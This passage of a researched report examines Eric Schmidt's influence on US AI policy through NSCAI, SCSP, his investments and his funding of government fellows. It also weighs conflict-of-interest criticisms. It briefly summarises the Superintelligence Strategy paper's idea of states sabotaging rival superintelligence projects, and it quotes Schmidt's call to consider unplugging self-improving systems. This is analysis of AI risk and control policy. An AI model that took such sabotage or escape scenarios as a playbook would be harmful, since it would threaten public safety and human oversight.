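SCSP has since applied the same approach to more technologies. Its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), argued that the years from 2025 to 2030 would be decisive, and covered chips and communication networks as well as AI. SCSP later set up a commission on fusion energy, which in 2025 called for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion. Fusion is relevant to AI because data centers use a great deal of electricity, and Schmidt has come to see power supply as a greater limit on American AI than chips.

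Innovation Endeavors does not mention China in its investment themes, and it presents chips and energy as business opportunities without making SCSP's national security arguments. Its other partners may have views on China, but Schmidt's opinions are not evidence of theirs. Not all investments by Schmidt's organizations have matched his policy views. In 2019, one of his foundations made an investment that critics link to Chinese AI.

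The firm could still gain from SCSP's proposals, whatever its partners think of China, because federal money for chips and power would probably help some young companies in those industries. This shared interest is easier to establish than a shared goal.

### How Schmidt's views have changed

Schmidt has consistently wanted the United States to lead in AI, but he has changed his mind about how much governments should regulate it and how far the country should go to win.

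Schmidt was already worried about an arms race in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Henry Kissinger and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They thought AI weapons would be harder to control than nuclear ones, because countries can count each other's missiles but software is easy to copy and hide. They urged rival powers to discuss limits anyway. Schmidt's 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article with Ylli Bajraktari, *America Could Lose the Tech Contest With China*, focused much more on winning and called for a national technology strategy.

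The next year, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a pause because it would "simply benefit China". He also told NBC in May 2023 that the industry should work out the first safety rules itself because, he said, nobody in government understood the technology well enough. That position was convenient for an investor in AI companies, but his worry about government expertise was reasonable when few governments had staff who could test an advanced model.

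Schmidt soon wanted more outside scrutiny. In an October 2023 Financial Times article, he and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international panel of AI experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes research for governments but doesn't regulate anyone. In December 2024 he went further and told ABC that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". This would apply only to a system that had reached a particular danger point, so it was not a call for a general pause.

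*Genesis*, which came out the month before, is more hopeful. Schmidt wrote it with Kissinger, who died in 2023, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. They expected AI to bring great advances in science and wealth, and asked how people could keep their dignity and control alongside machines that might surpass them.

The largest change came in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues against a secret US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It argues that China would see such a project as a threat to its survival and might hack it or even attack its data centers before it could succeed. The United States, it says, would do the same to a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff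 "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

They also propose keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, and making more chips in the United States. So they still support competition, and their section on chips would fit easily into the NSCAI report, but they give up the idea that one country could safely race to a decisive lead.

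The comparison with nuclear weapons is questionable. Deterrence requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed, and an AI breakthrough may be much harder to see than a missile test. Sabotage might also only delay a project, or lead to the war it was supposed to prevent. The authors respond that the standoff already exists, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger an attack. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it is much less certain that governments would act on it in a crisis.

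Schmidt was also changing his view of where China was strong. In January 2025 he responded to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with an article in the Washington Post, *Will China's open-source AI end U.S. supremacy in the field?* He argued that the United States needed its own good open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Schmidt Sciences included the article in its list of AI news, a small sign that the charity doesn't keep its research entirely separate from his policy views.

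In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu, who works for him on China and AI policy, wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with building superhuman AI. They argued that Chinese companies were putting existing AI into ordinary products and that Americans should do more of the same. Schmidt was still enthusiastic about AI, and called it "underhyped" that November, The American Bazaar reported. The argument for using existing AI is the closest of his policy arguments to what Innovation Endeavors does, since most of the firm's AI companies apply the technology to a particular industry.

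## What do critics and defenders say about the combined influence?

Critics object that Schmidt advised the US government on AI, helped pay for some of its staff and campaigned for its subsidies while he and organizations connected to him held stakes in companies that could benefit. Defenders reply that the government needs people who understand technology, and that he followed the rules. The two sides mostly agree on the basic facts. Nobody has shown that Schmidt broke the law or that a company won a contract because of him. Much of the argument is therefore about whether the rules are strict enough.

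### Investing in AI while advising on it

In October 2022, CNBC reported that "Schmidt and entities connected to him" had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led NSCAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks corporate influence on government. That wording seems broad enough to include Innovation Endeavors, although it doesn't name the firm.

*Eric Schmidt Inc*, a 2023 report from the Bull Moose Project, a group that promotes "America First" policies, attributes at least 57 AI investments to Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors, based on the business database Crunchbase. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg also arrived at 57 in September 2023, but it counted startups, not investments, and included funds in which Schmidt only had a stake. One startup can receive several investments, so the matching numbers may be a coincidence, or someone may have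 confused startups with investments.

None of these counts measures how much money Schmidt had at stake. Schmidt (2023) told the House of Representatives in his *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* that he holds some investments as a passive limited partner in funds that other people manage. He wouldn't normally choose the companies those funds invest in. The Bull Moose Project's examples include the translation company Lilt because Schmidt had put money into a fund that invested in it. Innovation Endeavors' own deals also involve outside investors' money. A simple count gives all of these investments the same weight as a company Schmidt chose and funded himself.

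According to the Bull Moose Project, at least 12 companies linked to Schmidt received federal support. Innovation Endeavors had invested in several of them, including the military software company Rebellion Defense and the manufacturing startup Machina Labs, which had at least $4.8 million in contracts from the Defense Department and NASA. Innovation Endeavors also backed the rocket company Astra, which won a place in an Air Force innovation program that Schmidt had publicly promoted.

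Some of the larger figures are misleading. The Revolving Door Project says the firm invested at least $150 million in Rebellion. That would be 30% of the firm's $500 million fourth fund, so the figure is more likely the total from all investors. The group also says the Air Force chose Rebellion as one of the companies that could receive up to $950 million in contracts, but the Bull Moose Project's search of government data found only about $1.8 million in Defense Department contracts for Rebellion. Another example, a $2.2 million Energy Department contract for the materials company Citrine Informatics, dates from 2022, after NSCAI had closed.

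NSCAI gave advice but did not award contracts. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), an investigation for the news site The Wire China, found no evidence that the government had given special treatment to any company Schmidt had invested in. But advice can help a company in other ways. NSCAI's final report named the robotics company Covariant among those that could "win the market" for a new generation of industrial software. Schmidt was an investor in Radical Ventures, a fund that owned part of Covariant.

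Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were "absolutely a conflict of interest". He called this "technically legal for a variety of reasons" but wrong, according to a Fox News Digital story in the Sherbrooke Record. The story also reported no indication that Schmidt had broken any law or ethics rule as chair, or made money as a direct result of his commission work.

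Schmidt's spokesperson complained to Northrop that critics who offer no solutions attack successful business people for helping the government for free, even when those people follow the rules on conflicts of interest. A spokesperson for SCSP said that NSCAI's commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies, and left discussions in which they thought they had a conflict.

The second reply reasonably answers the charge of favoring one company, but it doesn't address Shaub's broader concern, because an investor with stakes across the AI industry could gain from a general rise in federal AI spending, which was NSCAI's main recommendation. Schmidt could hardly have stayed out of that discussion and still chaired the commission. Other commissioners faced the same problem, including Andy Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, and Safra Catz, who then ran Oracle.

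The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued NSCAI for its records and obtained hundreds of pages, but not the commissioners' financial disclosures. EPIC did learn that the average disclosure was five pages long and Schmidt's was 38, according to the Bull Moose Project. The government therefore had a detailed account of his investments, which would have helped outsiders judge his influence if it had been public.

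Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, made the same complaint in a December 2022 letter to the defense secretary, which her office published as *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). She wrote that Schmidt's investments and the lack of disclosure "create the appearance" that advisory boards are a tool for profiteering. She also promoted a bill that would make agencies publish their advisers' ethics and recusal records. Requiring disclosure would be a more useful reform than banning investors, since the government could keep its experts.

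Congress nevertheless repeated the arrangement with a new national security commission on biotechnology. Schmidt joined it in January 2023, although he had helped found First Spark Ventures, which invests in biotech. Shaub called the commission "a potential horror show" because it lacked safeguards. A person familiar with Schmidt's thinking told CNBC that he would give all his net profits from First Spark to charity. The pledge would remove most of his financial motive in that case, but it doesn't cover Innovation Endeavors.

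### From advice to law

NSCAI was unusually successful at getting its proposals into law. By June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation that it wrote had become law, according to Northrop, though most were probably provisions in larger bills. The 2023 defense authorization act referred to specific NSCAI recommendations and authorized $75 million to carry them out, according to the Revolving Door Project.

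Schmidt has spoken openly about how he influences government policy. At an NSCAI event in 2021, he said the staff had suggested writing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", and that this was "actually working". He said a separate team had had a similar impact through classified work. He advised those dealing with the government to start at the top and, if necessary, write officials' words for them.

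SCSP's spokesperson pointed out that elected officials are responsible for hearing all sides before they change a law. Congress was also free to reject NSCAI's text. But this safeguard works only if someone in government can tell good advice from bad, and Schmidt has said that few people there understand AI.

Some experts thought the advice was bad. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Stanford who studies Chinese AI, told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up" China's abilities and that the United States had a lasting lead. He also doubted that AI would greatly affect security or the economy within ten years, which now looks like a serious underestimate. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, objected to describing AI as a race, because racers want to reach the same place and the United States shouldn't want to copy China's uses of AI. Bajraktari, who ran NSCAI's staff,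 replied that its report described a competition over values and had two chapters on responsible use.

### Paying for government staff

In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. More than a dozen others there had worked for Schmidt or had other ties to him. Rachel Wallace, the office's general counsel at the time, later filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts of interest.

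Schmidt Futures funded the fellows indirectly. A 1970s law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow people from nonprofits, universities and local governments while someone outside the federal government pays them. For-profit companies can't sponsor these workers, and an LLC ran Schmidt Futures at the time. Schmidt Futures gave money to the Day One Project, an initiative of the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, which sponsored the fellows.

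In December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows that the federation had placed in government, including at the Energy Department and the Federal Trade Commission. It said Schmidt had installed "allies" across the government. The Project belongs to a nonprofit watchdog, Campaign for Accountability, and began as a campaign about Google. Oracle, a rival of Google, acknowledged in 2016 that it was a funder.

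The evidence is weaker than the word "allies" suggests. The Project describes specific ties to Schmidt for about five of the fellows, including the two White House employees in Politico's story. It says another fellow, a climate specialist, had no known connection to him. Schmidt helped fund a program that put two dozen people in government, but this doesn't mean he chose them or that they worked for him.

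In its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), Schmidt Futures called the White House office "chronically underfunded" and said that leading organizations had supported the office for decades. Schmidt Futures also said it was only one of 20 contributors to the Day One Project. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, a spokesperson later said that Schmidt Futures provided no more than 30% of the project's money.

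Both replies can be true and still leave the question of influence largely open. If 20 contributors gave equal amounts, each would provide 5%, so one that gave close to 30% would have far more influence than the rest. The Tech Transparency Project also found a magazine article that said Schmidt Futures "led" the effort to set up the Day One Project.

Officials knew where some of the money came from. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House office to request records and cited an internal email that Politico had obtained. According to the email, the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a fellow and then became the office's acting chief of staff.

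The Federation of American Scientists' *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, an interview with its first fellow, John Whitmer, presents the program as a way for experts to do a "tour of service" in government. The federation benefits from the donations, so its praise is unsurprising, but Whitmer's example is still useful. He worked for the director of a federal education research institute, and although he also advised Schmidt Futures, it is hard to see how education research would have helped Schmidt's investments much.

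Critics also say that Schmidt picked Craig Martell, who became the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in 2022. Martell said he had helped Schmidt Futures work out what kind of person the job needed, and later suspected that the conversation had been "a covert interview". The deputy defense secretary then asked him to apply. According to the Sherbrooke Record, Schmidt Futures denied any role in the hiring and never employed or paid him.

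### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion to expand chip manufacturing and research in the United States. The Tech Transparency Project argued in a 2023 investigation that Schmidt helped shape the act and that his network stood to profit from it.

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in 2019 that he had "received input" from Schmidt on an early plan for technology funding. Schmidt signed a letter to Biden about it in April 2021 and another to congressional leaders in February 2022, and argued for the bill in the Wall Street Journal that June. He said NSCAI had "played a big role" in getting a version through the Senate. He had also given more than $3 million to a political committee linked to Schumer.

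The claim that Schmidt benefited is mostly an inference. The Project lists chip companies in which his foundation and some of his investment vehicles held shares, and notes that one vehicle, Steel Perlot, invested in a chip startup less than three weeks after Biden signed the act. It lists no chip holdings for Innovation Endeavors. When the Project published its account, the government was still receiving expressions of interest from manufacturers, so it was too early to say who had gained.

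Two companies on the list, TSMC and Micron, later won billions of dollars in grants. The shares belonged to the Schmidt Family Foundation, not to Schmidt himself. Both companies are so large that many pension funds also own shares in them.

America's Frontier Fund, the nonprofit investor with close staff ties to Schmidt's other work, had a more direct interest. It told the tax authorities it expected $100 million in contracts from US agencies by the end of 2023, and it paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022. Its spokesperson said it did not lobby for the act's passage and had neither applied for nor received money under it. Another spokesperson told Northrop that Schmidt had given the fund a charitable grant and had "no role in investment decisions". Schmidt's network could have profited, but the Project didn't show that it did.

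A smaller but better supported criticism is that Schmidt's July 2022 letter to the Wall Street Journal called the bill "vital" without mentioning his investments. His spokesperson told the Project that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" in his government roles. Those requirements don't apply to a letter in a newspaper, but readers would have wanted to know about the investments.

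### The Hillhouse investment

In 2019, while Schmidt chaired NSCAI and was warning about Chinese AI, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The Schmidts' charity still held more than $16 million there in the latest tax return available to the Tech Transparency Project in April 2024. Hillhouse had set up a $150 million AI fund with a Chinese state research academy and led an investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. NSCAI's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" in a discussion of how to compete with China.

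The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that Schmidt's warnings were insincere. The investment equaled about 1% of the Fund's assets in 2021, and it is unclear whether he chose it. Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* quotes the group's director, Michelle Kuppersmith, on Schmidt's "personal investments" in China's AI industry, but the Hillhouse investment belonged to the charity, not Schmidt.

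The Project also found that in September 2019 someone at Schmidt Futures asked NSCAI's staff to suggest people in AI for Schmidt to meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director at the commission replied that they would be "happy to help out". This raises a clearer question about the rules than the Project's other finding, because government advisers may not use public employees' time for private purposes. The emails don't show what help the staff gave, and meeting Chinese AI experts could also have helped Schmidt as chair of an AI commission. SCSP declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

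### The case for his influence

Lawmakers from both parties have sought Schmidt's advice. Mac Thornberry, a Republican, appointed him to NSCAI and later joined SCSP's board. Schumer called him a "helpful resource" and invited him to the Senate's private forums on AI in 2023. *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt's statement for one of those forums, described SCSP as a nonpartisan nonprofit. That description is accurate, but being a nonpartisan nonprofit doesn't make SCSP independent of Schmidt, who founded and funds it.

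Two of Schmidt's defenders had taken part in his policy work. They were well placed to judge his motives but weren't neutral. Robert Atkinson, who had advised SCSP, said that Schmidt "could be spending his money on a yacht". Atkinson ran the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in Chinese technology, called Schmidt "100 percent sincere". Rieschel had belonged to a group Schmidt organized in 2020 to write a China strategy for the next administration.

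Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Northrop that the government can't shut out private interests completely, and that it should handle conflicts of interest carefully without driving away "people like Eric Schmidt". This defense is more useful because it doesn't depend on Schmidt's motives. Bateman had asked Schmidt to write the foreword to one of his reports, but the argument is persuasive, since the people who know most about AI usually have money in it. It is also compatible with most of what Warren and EPIC wanted.

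Jack Poulson, a former Google engineer who runs the watchdog Tech Inquiry, accepted that many people now see movement between industry and government as good. But he complained that he had "never heard how the conflicts of interests" should be reduced.

### The debate since 2025

By 2025, Schmidt was part of a much larger movement of technology executives into politics. In *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, a June article set at SCSP's annual AI+ Expo in Washington, Goldman (2025) saw AI companies becoming part of the government's work. That makes Schmidt look less exceptional than he did in 2018.

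Schmidt's business interests have also grown. The Revolving Door Project's 2026 profile focuses on energy. He has urged Congress to provide more power for AI "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever", and he founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build AI data centers. He also chairs SandboxAQ, which has spent $450,000 on federal lobbying since 2023. These links between his advice and his business are more direct than most from his time at NSCAI, because he founded or leads the companies. However, he no longer chairs a government commission on AI.

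The profile does not mention Schmidt's stake in Anthropic, and most of the other critical accounts predate the company's rise in value. He invested in May 2021, two months after NSCAI published its final report and more than four months before the commission closed. So his most valuable known AI investment dates from the period CNBC examined. There is no evidence that NSCAI's work made Anthropic valuable, but almost any major AI law could now affect his fortune.

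Schmidt's recent policy views don't consistently favor Anthropic, though. He wants open American models, which would compete with the closed ones Anthropic sells.
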